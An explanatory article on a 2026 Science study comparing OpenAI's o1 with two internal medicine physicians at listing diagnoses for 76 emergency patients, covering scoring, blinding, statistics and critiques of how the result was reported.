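# The 2026 Science study comparing OpenAI's o1 with doctors at emergency room diagnosis

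## The study, the models and the way diagnoses were scored

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, describes six experiments comparing doctors with OpenAI's AI models, mostly at diagnosis. A team at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, led the work, which was published in *Science* on 30 April 2026. The result that made the news came from an experiment on 76 emergency patients. Using only the notes made on arrival, OpenAI's o1 listed the exact diagnosis or a very close one for 67 percent of them, while two doctors with the same notes did so for 55 and 50 percent. The other five experiments used written cases. All the models in the study are large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and answer in text.

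### How doctors arrive at a diagnosis

A hypothetical 61-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with chest pain and shortness of breath. At triage, the first assessment, a nurse decides how soon she must see a doctor and notes a fast pulse and low oxygen. From this, a doctor might list a heart attack, a blood clot in the lungs, pneumonia and a tear in the aorta as possible causes. Such a list, usually in order of likelihood, is called a differential diagnosis. The emergency physician then learns that she had knee surgery three weeks ago and sees that one calf is swollen. Her ECG shows no sign of a heart attack, so the clot moves to the top of the list. The torn aorta is unlikely but stays on the list because missing it could kill her. A scan shows the clot before she moves to a ward.

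In the emergency experiment, Brodeur and colleagues asked for a diagnosis at three moments, which they call touchpoints: triage, the emergency physician's evaluation, and admission. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025), a later project by much of the same team, shows how much additional information helps. The team split 377 published cases into successive pieces of information and gave these to OpenAI's o3 model one at a time. After the first piece, o3's list of diagnoses included the right one in 27 percent of cases. By the fifth, its accuracy had risen by 28 percentage points.

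The two doctors who competed with o1 on the emergency records were attending physicians in internal medicine, not emergency medicine, and so were the two who scored the answers. In the United States, an attending physician is a fully qualified doctor who has final responsibility for a patient, while a resident is a qualified doctor still training in a specialty. Internal medicine physicians specialise in adult illness and often take over after admission. Emergency physicians treat anyone who comes to the emergency room, and much of their job is deciding who is in danger and who can go home.

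### Four models, two of them on trial

The study tested o1-preview, which OpenAI released on 12 September 2024, and the finished o1, released on 5 December, according to the methods in an earlier version of the paper, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. It compared them with the older GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and GPT-4o followed in 2024.

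Both o1 models are reasoning models. GPT-4 starts writing its answer at once unless the user tells it to work in steps. OpenAI trained the o1 models to produce a long stretch of intermediate text before answering, in which the model can try an approach, check it and drop it. This takes more computing per question, but on a medical case it lets the model check one candidate disease after another against the findings. "Reasoning" is a technical term here. Arya Rao, a biomedical informaticist at Harvard Medical School who took no part in the study, cautioned in remarks reprinted in Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World E.R. Patients* that this trained sequence of steps differs from the reasoning that medical students learn.

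The emergency experiment used o1, while the other five used o1-preview. Some news reports confused the two. Smithsonian magazine, for example, reported that the researchers had given real hospital records to a preview version of o1. This is an easy mistake to make because the abstract in *Science* refers to "the LLM" throughout, as if there were only one. No single model went through all six experiments, so a strong score for o1-preview on a written case is only indirect evidence about o1, and vice versa.

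### Why written cases became the test

Brodeur and colleagues trace the habit of testing diagnostic software on written cases to Ledley and Lusted (1959), in *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, which also appeared in *Science*. Forty years later Fieschi and Gouvernet, in *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*, valued the article chiefly for its model of how a doctor thinks, which has three steps. The doctor first uses logic to list every disease that could account for the findings. Next comes probability, by Bayes' formula:

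P(disease | findings) = P(findings | disease) × P(disease) / P(findings)

The first term on the right, how often patients with the disease show these findings, is the kind of information textbooks contain. The second, how common the disease is, varies with the place and the season. In the last step the doctor picks the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the best average outcome when each possible result is weighted by its probability. Fieschi and Gouvernet pointed out that the model works best for a patient with one illness and that it treats all the findings as if they arrived together. Conditions in an emergency department are far from this, as the case of the woman with the blood clot shows.

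The programs that followed needed hard cases with known answers. The *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) has published such cases since 1923 as clinicopathological conferences (CPCs), in which an expert reasons aloud about a difficult case from Massachusetts General Hospital before the confirmed diagnosis is revealed. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, ran their program on 19 of them. INTERNIST-1 held profiles of more than 500 diseases, which took 15 person-years to develop. It ranked diseases by score, adding points for findings the disease would explain and subtracting points for expected findings that were absent and for findings left unexplained. It did about as well as the hospital's own doctors and worse than the expert discussants. Miller and colleagues chose CPCs because the cases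 are challenging and detailed enough for a computer to analyse, but warned against using them to validate a program for clinical use.

That warning still holds, but researchers have kept using the cases. In *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge*, Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman (2023) pasted 70 CPCs into GPT-4. Because the cases are shared, researchers can compare a new model with programs from decades ago, which they couldn't do with a hospital's private records. But a CPC is a teaching text. Doctors have already gone through the record, kept what matters and put it in order, and Buckley and colleagues call the cases highly curated and dense with information. The emergency experiment is interesting because the model received the notes as staff had written them.

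### The Bond score

A differential is a list, so marking it right or wrong loses a good deal. The study's main yardstick for diagnosis comes from Bond, Schwartz and colleagues (2012), in *Differential Diagnosis Generators*, who compared four diagnostic programs on 20 test cases and scored each list from one to five. Later researchers use a variant that runs from 0 to 5 and has no 1. Kanjee and colleagues published a real case for each level, with the list that GPT-4 gave:

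- 5, the list contains the actual diagnosis. The patient had inflammation of the brain from Behçet disease, a disorder of the blood vessels, and GPT-4 named it.
- 4, something very close but not exact. The patient had an inflamed heart muscle from infection with the bacterium *Listeria*. GPT-4 listed heart inflammation from many other causes.
- 3, something closely related that might have helped. The infection was *Erysipelothrix*, a rare one. GPT-4 offered a run of other bacterial infections of the skin.
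- 2, something related but unlikely to help. Protein deposits in the vessels of the brain had set off inflammation there; GPT-4 suggested autoimmune and infectious kinds of brain inflammation.
- 0, nothing close. The patient had a rare form of dermatomyositis, an autoimmune disease of skin and muscle, and GPT-4's list began with a fungal infection, valley fever.

The score doesn't depend on where the right diagnosis appears in the list. When Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview the *Erysipelothrix* case, it listed anthrax first and the true infection third, and still scored a 5. Long lists also lose no points, even though they are more likely to include the right diagnosis. GPT-4's lists averaged nine diagnoses in the 2023 test. For the emergency patients, the researchers cut every list to five diagnoses, which removes most of that problem. They then counted the share of lists that scored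 4 or 5, so a 3, which might have helped a doctor, counted the same as a 0.

### Who scores, and against whom

A rater has to judge whether an answer counts as "very close", and one who expects the AI to do well may judge a vague answer generously. Blinded rating guards against this by hiding whether a person or an AI wrote the answer. Doctors and LLMs write differently, so the style of the answers has to be disguised too. For the emergency experiment, Brodeur and colleagues used software to extract the disease names from each answer and a second LLM to spell out abbreviations such as PE for pulmonary embolism. An emergency physician on the team compared 100 of the disguised lists with the originals and found that 99 had the same meaning. The researchers don't describe disguising the answers for the written cases, where the raters saw only o1-preview's answers.

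Two raters scored each answer separately and then settled their differences. To show how far they had agreed beforehand, the researchers give the percentage of identical scores and also Cohen's kappa (κ), which takes out the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Suppose two raters each approve nine test plans in ten. If they scored at random at that rate, they would still agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 87 percent, kappa is (0.87 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.28. Similarly, two doctors who judged o1-preview's choice of next test in the CPCs agreed on 87 percent of plans, but their kappa was only 0.26 because most plans got the top mark. The emergency raters agreed on 54 percent of lists but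 reached a kappa of 0.51 because their scores ranged more widely. Kanjee and colleagues had a kappa of 0.57 with the same scale and called it moderate. Another pair of doctors could well have set many individual scores one step higher or lower.

For the human side of the comparison, the researchers mostly relied on historical controls, groups whose results an earlier study had recorded. This keeps costs down and allows large numbers, but something besides the model may have changed between the two studies. *DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 are comparable in a complex diagnostic challenge* (Chan, Xu and Lv, 2025) compared a Chinese reasoning model with GPT-4's scores from 2023, and named selection bias and confounding as limits of the design. Its two sets of cases overlapped only partly. Brodeur and colleagues did better by giving o1-preview the same cases as the earlier participants, though the raters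 and working conditions could still differ.

### The six experiments

The doctors' results on the CPCs come from *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025). Doctors' results on a set of unpublished cases come from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial among doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine.

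| Experiment | Cases | Model | Human comparison group | When the humans did the cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published NEJM puzzles (CPCs) | 143; 136 for choosing the next test | o1-preview | Doctors in the study by McDuff and colleagues, on 101 of the cases | Earlier study |
| Written reasoning on virtual patients (NEJM Healer) | 20, each in four stages | o1-preview | Attending physicians (80 responses) and residents (72 responses) | Earlier study |
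| Treatment and next steps (Grey Matters) | 5 | o1-preview | 92 doctors: 46 with GPT-4, 46 with conventional resources | Earlier study |
| Unpublished diagnostic cases | 6 | o1-preview | 50 doctors: 25 with GPT-4, 25 with conventional resources | Earlier study, by Goh and colleagues |
| Probability of disease before and after a test | 5 | o1-preview | 553 practitioners | Earlier study |
| Emergency department records | 76 patients, three touchpoints each | o1 | 2 attending physicians in internal medicine | Same study, same records |

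The phrase "a baseline of hundreds of physicians" in the *Science* abstract is accurate, but most of those physicians took part only in the probability task. That task had 553 participants, of whom 290 were residents and 202 were attending physicians. The other 61 were nurse practitioners or physician assistants, who diagnose and treat patients but are not physicians. The other tasks add at most 144 doctors, with 92 in the management task, 50 in the unpublished cases and only two in the emergency test. The total is lower if anyone took part in both of the earlier trials.

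The US National Institutes of Health, Harvard Medical School, Stanford University, and the Macy and Moore foundations funded the study. Brodeur and colleagues list no AI company among their funders, though some of the researchers have ties to the industry. Adam Rodman, one of the three senior authors, is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI. Eric Horvitz works for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and the team used o1 through Microsoft's cloud service. Raja-Elie Abdulnour works for the Massachusetts Medical Society, which publishes the NEJM, the source of two of the case sets. Zahir Kanjee receives royalties from two medical publishers. Jonathan Chen, another senior author, declared a software company he co-founded, paid expert witness work and speaking fees.

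The raters were co-authors of the paper. Rodman and Kanjee scored the CPCs, the unpublished cases and the emergency lists, and two others scored the virtual patients and the management cases. The emergency lists were the only answers the raters scored without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written them.

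## The emergency department test on 76 patients

OpenAI's o1, the older GPT-4o and two doctors read the same notes from real emergency patients' hospital records and listed the diagnoses they thought possible for each patient. The hospital had already treated these patients, and the experiment had no effect on anyone's care, as Smithsonian Magazine noted. A press release credited the model with beating doctors in "emergency room decisions", which Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, called too optimistic. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, he described the task as "blinded second-opinion differential diagnosis generation".

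### Choosing the patients

An earlier version of the paper describes the methods most fully. Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected 80 patients from a two-week period at Beth Israel Deaconess, all of whom the hospital had admitted from the emergency room to its general medicine service or medical intensive care unit. They could not retrieve the data for one patient, so the earlier version covers 79. The *Science* paper covers 76 and reports slightly higher percentages for o1 and both doctors.

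The 76 patients were chosen at random, so the researchers could not pick the most interesting cases. The NEJM's editors, by contrast, select cases for its clinicopathological conferences because they are instructive. The random sample should include plenty of ordinary illness, in roughly the proportions in which it reaches the medical wards of a large Boston teaching hospital.

The draw covered only admitted patients. Most people who come to an American emergency department go home the same day, so the sample excluded them. It also excluded anyone who went from the emergency room to a surgical ward. A practical reason to restrict the sample this way is that patients who stay in hospital have more tests and see doctors more often, so their records usually end with a diagnosis that researchers can use as the right answer. Someone who goes home with stomach pain that clears up may never get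 a diagnosis.

### What the record contained at each touchpoint

For each patient the team took three sets of data from the electronic health record, one for each touchpoint.

| Touchpoint | Who wrote the notes | What they contained |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Nurse | Age, sex, main complaint, presumptive diagnosis, triage note, acuity number, means of arrival, first vital signs |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | Emergency department doctors, often a resident and then the attending | History of the illness, physical examination, medical decision making, imaging reports, laboratory results |
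| Admission to the ward or intensive care | Admitting doctors, often a resident and then the attending | Main complaint on admission, history of the illness, physical examination, assessment and plan |

The acuity number is the nurse's rating of how urgently the patient needs a doctor. Most American hospitals use a five-level scale, with 1 for patients who need help immediately. For the hypothetical woman with the blood clot, the triage data might say that she is 61, came by ambulance with chest pain and shortness of breath, and has an acuity of 2, a pulse of 118 and low oxygen. The nurse's note would add a few sentences, which might not mention her knee surgery if nobody had asked about it.

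The second set of data is much more detailed, because the team took it from the record as it stood at the end of the emergency visit. By then the record would probably contain a radiologist's report of her chest scan. It would also have a passage headed "medical decision making", in which emergency doctors write down what they suspect and why. The "assessment and plan" in the admission note is similar, and usually begins with the admitting doctor's leading diagnosis. Where a resident had written the note, the team also took the attending's attestation, a signed addition that confirms or corrects it. At the later touchpoints, o1 and the two doctors therefore read other doctors' opinions along with the findings, as doctors giving a second opinion normally do. Even the triage data included a presumptive diagnosis.

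"We didn't preprocess the data at all," Adam Rodman said in the Harvard press release, reprinted in Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026). The researchers chose which parts of the record to extract but did not clean up the text. Rodman had expected "a fun experiment" that wouldn't work very well.

The records were still fairly short because they covered only the time from arrival to admission. Rodman acknowledged to NPR, in a report Michigan Public ran as *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, that o1 would probably have done less impressively with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. The records were also entirely text, so if the woman had a chest scan, o1 and the doctors read the radiologist's report but did not see the images.

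### Four lists for every patient

The researchers gave each set of data to o1 and GPT-4o with a standardised prompt, and gave the same data to two attending physicians, both board-certified in internal medicine. The doctors could not examine the patient or ask questions. Neither was an emergency physician. Kristen Panthagani, a doctor training in emergency medicine, objected to this in You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* the day after the study was published.

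Four participants assessing 76 patients at three touchpoints would produce 912 lists. The two raters' agreement covers 911, which suggests that one list was missing. In the earlier version, with 79 patients, three were missing. One doctor had left two unanswered and o1 had left one, and Brodeur and colleagues scored each as 0. This few missing lists could change a result by a patient or two at most.

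According to Scientific Frontline, the researchers also asked the model to recommend next steps. The published results for the 76 emergency patients include scores only for the diagnoses, not for the tests or treatment o1 would have chosen.

### Settling the right answer

Zahir Kanjee and Adam Rodman supplied the correct diagnoses used to score the lists. Brodeur and colleagues identify them by initials in the earlier version. Each read the patient's entire record separately and wrote down a final diagnosis. The record included follow-up visits, so they could use a biopsy result that came back weeks later or a recovery that pointed to one cause over another. When they disagreed, they met and settled on an answer.

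Kanjee and Rodman, who wrote the answer key, also scored the lists. They knew what they meant by the key and could apply it consistently, but nobody else checked it, and they also decided what counted as "very close" to it. The methods describe the final diagnoses before the lists, and if the work followed that order, no list from o1 could have influenced the key. A mistake in the key would then have lowered the score of whoever was right about that patient, whether doctor or model. A separate panel of raters would have been better, mainly because both men were senior members of the team and had an interest in the result, though disguising the lists was meant to protect against that.

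### Disguising the lists

The software described earlier reduced every answer to a ranked list of at most five disease names, without abbreviations or explanations. Once converted, a busy doctor's "PE, ACS, PNA" (pulmonary embolism, acute coronary syndrome and pneumonia) and an LLM's long, evenly formatted answer looked much alike.

The emergency physician Adrian Haimovich compared 100 of the disguised lists with the originals, and one failed the check. The software had turned its diagnoses into follow-up tests, and the team disguised that list by hand. At that error rate, several of the lists that nobody checked could also be garbled. They would probably be too few to alter the results much, but a garbled list would score 0 however good the original was.

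The raters also had to guess whether each list came from a person or an AI, or choose "can't tell." One rater chose "can't tell" for 83.6 percent of the lists and guessed correctly for 15.2 percent. The other chose it for 94.4 percent and guessed correctly for 3.1 percent. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the blinding was successful.

That is clearly right for the second rater, but the first rater's figures support it less well. If the percentages are shares of all 911 lists, as they appear to be, he correctly identified the source of about 138 lists and got only about 11 wrong. He rarely guessed, but more than nine in ten of his guesses were right, so something in the wording of roughly one list in seven must still have revealed its author. If the lists he recognised were evenly spread, there were about 11 or 12 for each participant at each touchpoint. To produce o1's lead at triage,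 he would have had to score most of these with a strong bias and then persuade a colleague who could hardly ever tell who had written a list. This is unlikely, though bias could still have had a small effect.

### How the two raters scored

The raters gave exactly the same score to 496 of the 911 lists (54 percent), with a kappa of 0.51, which Brodeur and colleagues call moderate agreement. This is almost certainly a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two scores are close. The researchers say they used weighted kappa for the written cases, and an ordinary kappa would be lower here. If the raters had used all five scores on the Bond scale equally often, they would have agreed by chance on 20 percent of lists, and ordinary kappa would be (0.54 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or about 0.43. It would be lower still if they had favoured some scores.

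Two doctors scoring the same list against the same final diagnosis therefore gave different scores nearly half the time, though the scores were often close. A disagreement affects the main result only if one doctor gave a 4 or 5, which counts as a success, and the other gave a 3 or lower. They settled each difference by discussion, and the results use the agreed scores.

Michigan Public describes one of the patients, who came to the hospital with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that had travelled to the lungs. The patient improved at first and then got worse, and the medical team suspected that the clot medication wasn't working. The record also mentioned a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart. The model suggested that lupus might explain the decline, which turned out to be correct.

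An inflamed heart and a clot in the lungs (pulmonary embolism) can both cause chest pain and breathlessness. Once a record lists a clot, it is natural to attribute any new symptoms to it. To suggest lupus, a reader has to consider that an old entry in the medical history might explain them. If the raters' final diagnosis was heart inflammation caused by lupus, a list that included it would score 5. A list that had heart inflammation from some other cause would probably score 4, as GPT-4's did in the published case of *Listeria* infection, and would count just the same. A list of reasons why treatment for a clot might fail would count as a miss. In the experiment, the AI read the notes afterwards, although in the broadcast version of the story it steps in while the medical team is puzzling over the patient. The report doesn't include the two competing doctors' results for this patient.

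### The results

A list counted as a success if it scored 4 or 5, regardless of where the correct diagnosis appeared in it. Some reactions to the study missed this. Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, told the Science Media Centre that o1 "identified the correct diagnosis in 67% of triage cases", which makes it sound as if the model gave only one answer per case.

The table gives the number of patients out of 76, the percentage that Brodeur and colleagues report, and, in brackets, a 95 percent confidence interval calculated from the number of patients.

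| Touchpoint | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51, or 67.1% (56 to 77) | 42, or 55.3% (44 to 66) | 38, or 50.0% (39 to 61) |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 55, or 72.4% (61 to 81) | 47, or 61.8% (51 to 72) | 40, or 52.6% (42 to 63) |
| Admission | 62, or 81.6% (71 to 89) | 60, or 78.9% (69 to 87) | 53, or 69.7% (59 to 79) |

The paper shows GPT-4o's results in a bar chart but gives no percentages for them in the text. It reports that o1 scored better than or about the same as GPT-4o at every touchpoint, and that GPT-4o, like the others, improved as it received more information.

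At triage, with little more than a nurse's note and a set of vital signs, o1 included the correct diagnosis for 51 of the 76 patients, compared with 42 for Physician 1 and 38 for Physician 2. At the second touchpoint, after reading the emergency department's full notes and test results, the doctors managed 47 and 40, still fewer than o1 had at triage. The two doctors also differed a good deal from each other. Physician 1 did better with the triage notes than Physician 2 did with the full emergency record.

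Brodeur and colleagues write that o1's advantage was widest at triage, where there is least information, but their percentages only partly support this. The lead over Physician 1 shrank from nine patients at triage to eight at the second touchpoint, after the emergency physician's evaluation, and two at admission. Over Physician 2, it was 13, 15 and nine. The average lead over the two doctors was practically the same at the first two touchpoints, at 11 and 11.5 patients, and clearly changed only at admission. Between the second touchpoint and admission, each doctor gained 13 patients and o1 gained seven. The admission note contains another doctor's assessment of what is wrong, and this apparently helped the two doctors more than it helped o1, which had less room to improve.

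All three also failed fairly often. o1's list had no diagnosis close enough to the final one for 25 of the 76 patients at triage, and still for 14 at admission. The final diagnosis came from the whole record, including later visits, so for some of these patients the evidence may not have existed yet. Xing complained that the paper doesn't analyze where the model fails, and said its errors might be concentrated among elderly patients, people who don't speak English or people with unusual symptoms. He is right that average accuracy can't show this. But dividing the 25 failures at triage by age and language would leave only a handful in each group, so a reliable answer would need a much larger sample.

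### How much 76 patients can establish

Another 76 patients from the same wards would have given somewhat different percentages. The confidence intervals in the table show how large that variation could be. They come from Wilson's formula, where p is the share of successes, n is the number of patients and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval:

interval = [ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

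For o1 at triage, p is 51/76 and n is 76, so the interval runs from about 56 to 77 percent. Physician 1's interval runs from 44 to 66 percent. The two overlap, but that alone doesn't show that the difference could easily be chance.

The intervals alone don't justify that conclusion. Each interval allows for the possibility that the sample contained unusually easy or unusually hard patients. But o1 and the doctors had the same patients, so an easy sample would have helped all of them. A comparison of o1 with Physician 1 therefore depends on the patients on whom only one of them succeeded. If the two were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that succeeded on each of these patients.

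The published totals, 51 against 42, don't show how many such patients there were. The next table shows three possibilities that fit those totals. The P value in the last column is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one shown if o1 and the doctor were equally good.

| Both succeeded | Only o1 | Only Physician 1 | Neither | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 9 | 0 | 25 | 0.004 |
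| 35 | 16 | 7 | 18 | 0.09 |
| 17 | 34 | 25 | 0 | 0.30 |

In the top row, o1 correctly diagnosed every patient the doctor did, plus nine more, which by chance alone would be as unlikely as tossing nine heads in a row. In the bottom row, o1 and the doctor were right about largely different patients, so a lead of nine could easily arise by chance. The intervals overlap by the same amount in every row, so the overlap can't distinguish these cases.

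Brodeur and colleagues had the individual scores and used a mixed-effects logistic regression, which applies the same idea to several participants at once. In its simplest form such a model looks like this:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a + b(participant) + u(patient)

Here p is the probability that a given participant's list for a given patient scores 4 or 5, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds. At triage o1's odds were 51 to 25, or about 2, and Physician 1's were 42 to 34, or about 1.2. The term a sets the overall level, and b is higher for a participant who does better. The term u, which makes the model "mixed", differs for each patient. It is high for someone with an obvious pneumonia and low for someone with a rare disease that nobody suspected. The regression estimates how much patients vary in difficulty, so it can compare the participants on equally difficult patients. It also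 accounts for lists about the same patient not being independent evidence.

The researchers found significant differences with this method at triage and at the emergency physician's evaluation, but not at admission, using the usual threshold of P ≤ 0.05. At admission, Physician 1 was only two patients behind o1, but Physician 2 was nine behind. A real difference of that size can easily go undetected with 76 patients, so the admission result doesn't show that o1 and the doctors were equally good.

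A patient term accounts for chance in the choice of patients but not in the choice of doctors, and there were only two doctors. The significant results are therefore good evidence that o1 would also outscore these two doctors on similar patients, but much weaker evidence of how it would compare with a different pair.

### Why o1 could not have memorised the answers

If an LLM's training text included a published case and its solution, the model may reproduce the diagnosis without working it out. This could happen with the NEJM's puzzles, because the journal publishes the solutions and other doctors discuss them. Researchers can look for signs of memorisation, but as Carneiro told the Science Media Centre, they can't completely rule it out.

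The 76 patients' emergency records don't have this problem. They were in the hospital's own system, which is closed to the public, and the team accessed o1 through a private service. The final diagnoses used for scoring were also new, because Kanjee and Rodman wrote them for the study. Like the doctors, o1 had read a great deal about diseases such as lupus and pulmonary embolism, but it still had to work out from the notes which disease each patient had.

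Brodeur and colleagues have published their analysis code and scoring rubrics, but privacy rules and restrictions on the use of the data prevent them from releasing the patients' records. This makes the experiment hard to check, because outside doctors can't look up a final diagnosis they doubt.

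## What the emergency department test does and does not show

Many news outlets reported the result for the 76 patients as a win over doctors in the emergency room. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) compared o1's 67 percent with "55% for physicians", the score of the better of the two doctors. Angelo's Fortune story, *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (2026), says that the two doctors were internists, but its full headline places the comparison "in the ER" and adds the quotation "We're already at the ceiling". Peter Brodeur said that about multiple-choice tests, where models now score close to 100 percent, whereas o1 never scored above 82 percent on the emergency records.

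Other outlets were more careful. Smithsonian magazine said in its headline that the result doesn't mean computers will replace clinicians, and SAN's *AI outperforms doctors in diagnosis tests* included a similar warning. It also quoted Adam Rodman, a senior author on the study, as feeling "a little bit queasy" about how others might use the results.

Kristen Panthagani, the emergency medicine trainee who writes You Can Know Things, objected to the claim in headlines that AI had done better than ER doctors. She later added that NPR had changed its headline and issued a correction ("Not perfect, but progress"), and that TechCrunch had changed its headline and included comments from her post. Her link to the TechCrunch article contains the words "more accurate diagnoses than emergency room doctors", probably from the original headline.

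### Two internists and no emergency physician

Panthagani calls the claim that AI beat emergency physicians false, because the researchers didn't test any. She compares it to an LLM beating a dermatologist at a neurosurgery exam, which she would find neither surprising nor very useful to know. Emergency physicians regularly think of possible diagnoses from very little information, while internists have much less practice at this. She points out that the two internists fell behind o1 at the two touchpoints where emergency physicians usually take the lead. At admission, which is internists' work, the difference was no longer significant.

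Internists are a reasonable comparison group for naming the final diagnosis, which the raters used to judge each list. All 76 patients went on to a general medicine ward or a medical intensive care unit, and an emergency physician may never learn the final diagnosis. But the comparison doesn't show how emergency physicians would have done with the triage notes, and the headlines relied on the triage result.

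Emergency physicians might not have scored higher than the internists. Their practice at working with little information would help them, but Panthagani also says that they deliberately list dangerous conditions ahead of likelier ones, which could lower their scores on this test. If that habit had the larger effect, o1 would have outscored them by even more than it outscored the internists, without being any better at emergency work.

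Brodeur and colleagues compared only the two models and the two internists. The raters could also have scored the diagnoses that the emergency physicians wrote in their notes. The comparison would have been imperfect, since doctors don't write those notes to list five possibilities, but it would have shown what the doctors who treated these patients were thinking.

It is harder to defend having only two doctors. A standard 95 percent interval for the average score of a group, based on a sample of n doctors, is

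mean ± t × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of their scores and t depends on how many doctors there are. The two doctors' triage scores were 55.3 and 50.0 percent, so the mean is 52.6 and s is 3.7. For two doctors t is 12.7, and the interval runs from 19 to 86 percent. Nobody seriously expects the average internist to name the right disease for 86 percent of patients from a triage note. The interval is this wide because two scores reveal almost nothing about how much doctors differ. Ten doctors with the same spread would have narrowed it to about 3 points either side of the mean for these 76 patients.

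The paper's other experiments help somewhat because they had many more human participants. But those participants worked on written cases, and the model was o1-preview, so those experiments can't show whether these two internists were typical.

### When a good list gets a bad score

Panthagani is most frustrated by the idea that triage is about guessing the final diagnosis. When she first sees a patient, she wants to know whether they have something that could kill them. If she can list only five causes of chest pain, she puts a heart attack on the list before heartburn, even if heartburn is more likely.

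In an invented example, 100 people come to an emergency department with chest pain. Seventy have heartburn or a strained muscle, 20 are having a heart attack, and 10 have a clot in the lungs, a torn aorta or a collapsed lung. Doctor A lists the causes that could kill: heart attack, clot in the lungs, torn aorta, collapsed lung and ruptured oesophagus. Doctor B lists the causes that seem most likely: heartburn, a strained muscle, a heart attack, anxiety and inflamed rib cartilage. For simplicity, each doctor uses the same list for every patient.

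| | Doctor A (dangerous causes) | Doctor B (likely causes) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis on the list, all 100 patients | 30 (30%) | 90 (90%) |
| Dangerous conditions missed | 0 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Correct diagnosis on the list, 35 admitted patients | 30 (86%) | 25 (71%) |

Among all 100 patients, Doctor B looks three times as accurate as Doctor A but has missed ten people who might die, all of whom Doctor A caught. Scoring doctors only on whether the final diagnosis is on their list would therefore rank the wrong doctor higher, and an AI that diagnosed patients like Doctor B would appear to beat emergency physicians easily.

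The last row shows why the objection is less serious for this study. It covers only admitted patients, on the assumption that 65 of the 70 people with harmless conditions go home after their tests and the hospital admits the other five along with everyone in danger. Doctor A now has the higher score, because most of the patients for whom Doctor A's list was wrong have gone home. Brodeur and colleagues also included only admitted patients, so their sample should have had far fewer cases of heartburn than the waiting room did.

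Some of the problem remains, because people also enter hospital with kidney infections, flare-ups of gout or worsening heart failure. A doctor worried about the next hour may leave these off a list of five to make room for rarer illnesses that progress faster. But there is no particular reason to think the two internists did this, so such omissions probably don't explain much of o1's lead over them. The omissions would matter more for the claim about emergency physicians.

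Panthagani would rather know how often the AI misses deadly diagnoses. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that decisions in the emergency department are often about triage, immediate treatment and where the patient goes next, not diagnostic accuracy. They counted dangerous diagnoses in their experiment on virtual patients, where o1-preview had no significant advantage over doctors, but published no such count for the emergency patients.

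The researchers could still calculate a miss rate for quickly fatal conditions from the existing lists and final diagnoses, but 76 patients are too few for a precise estimate. If 15 of them had such a condition and o1 had listed it every time, its true miss rate could still be as high as 18 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/15), the upper 95 percent limit). An emergency department would need that limit to be much lower.

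### The work behind the notes

Panthagani writes that the emergency team decided which patients to see first, talked to them, examined them and chose their tests, and the model then read the results. How much this matters depends on the touchpoint.

According to the methods in the 2025 version of the paper by Brodeur and colleagues, the data at triage came only from the nurse. The nurse had still done skilled work by asking questions and deciding which answers to write down. By the later touchpoints, doctors had added their findings, test results and opinions. For the hypothetical woman with the blood clot, a doctor had asked about operations, looked at her calf and ordered a scan, and a radiologist had reported the clot. A model that then lists a clot has correctly read a diagnosis that other people made.

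The objection is therefore weakest for o1's 67 percent at triage, the figure in most headlines, and strongest for its 82 percent at admission. It doesn't affect the comparison with the two internists, who read the same notes and, like o1, couldn't examine the patients, but it does rule out the conclusion that o1 could have done the emergency team's job.

Rodman agrees. In an interview with Narang (2026) in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, he said that LLMs are very good at combining information a physician has gathered from other sources. He thinks the rest of the diagnostic process is just as important, and that LLMs are not at all good at it. It includes examining the patient, hearing the hesitation in someone's voice and phoning other people to find out more.

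Rodman has also called the emergency records "messy real-world data", in remarks reprinted by Smithsonian magazine, while Panthagani says the emergency team curated them. Both are right. Nobody tidied the text for the experiment, so any abbreviations and gaps the staff had left were still there. But trained staff had already decided what was worth recording, which makes diagnosis much easier.

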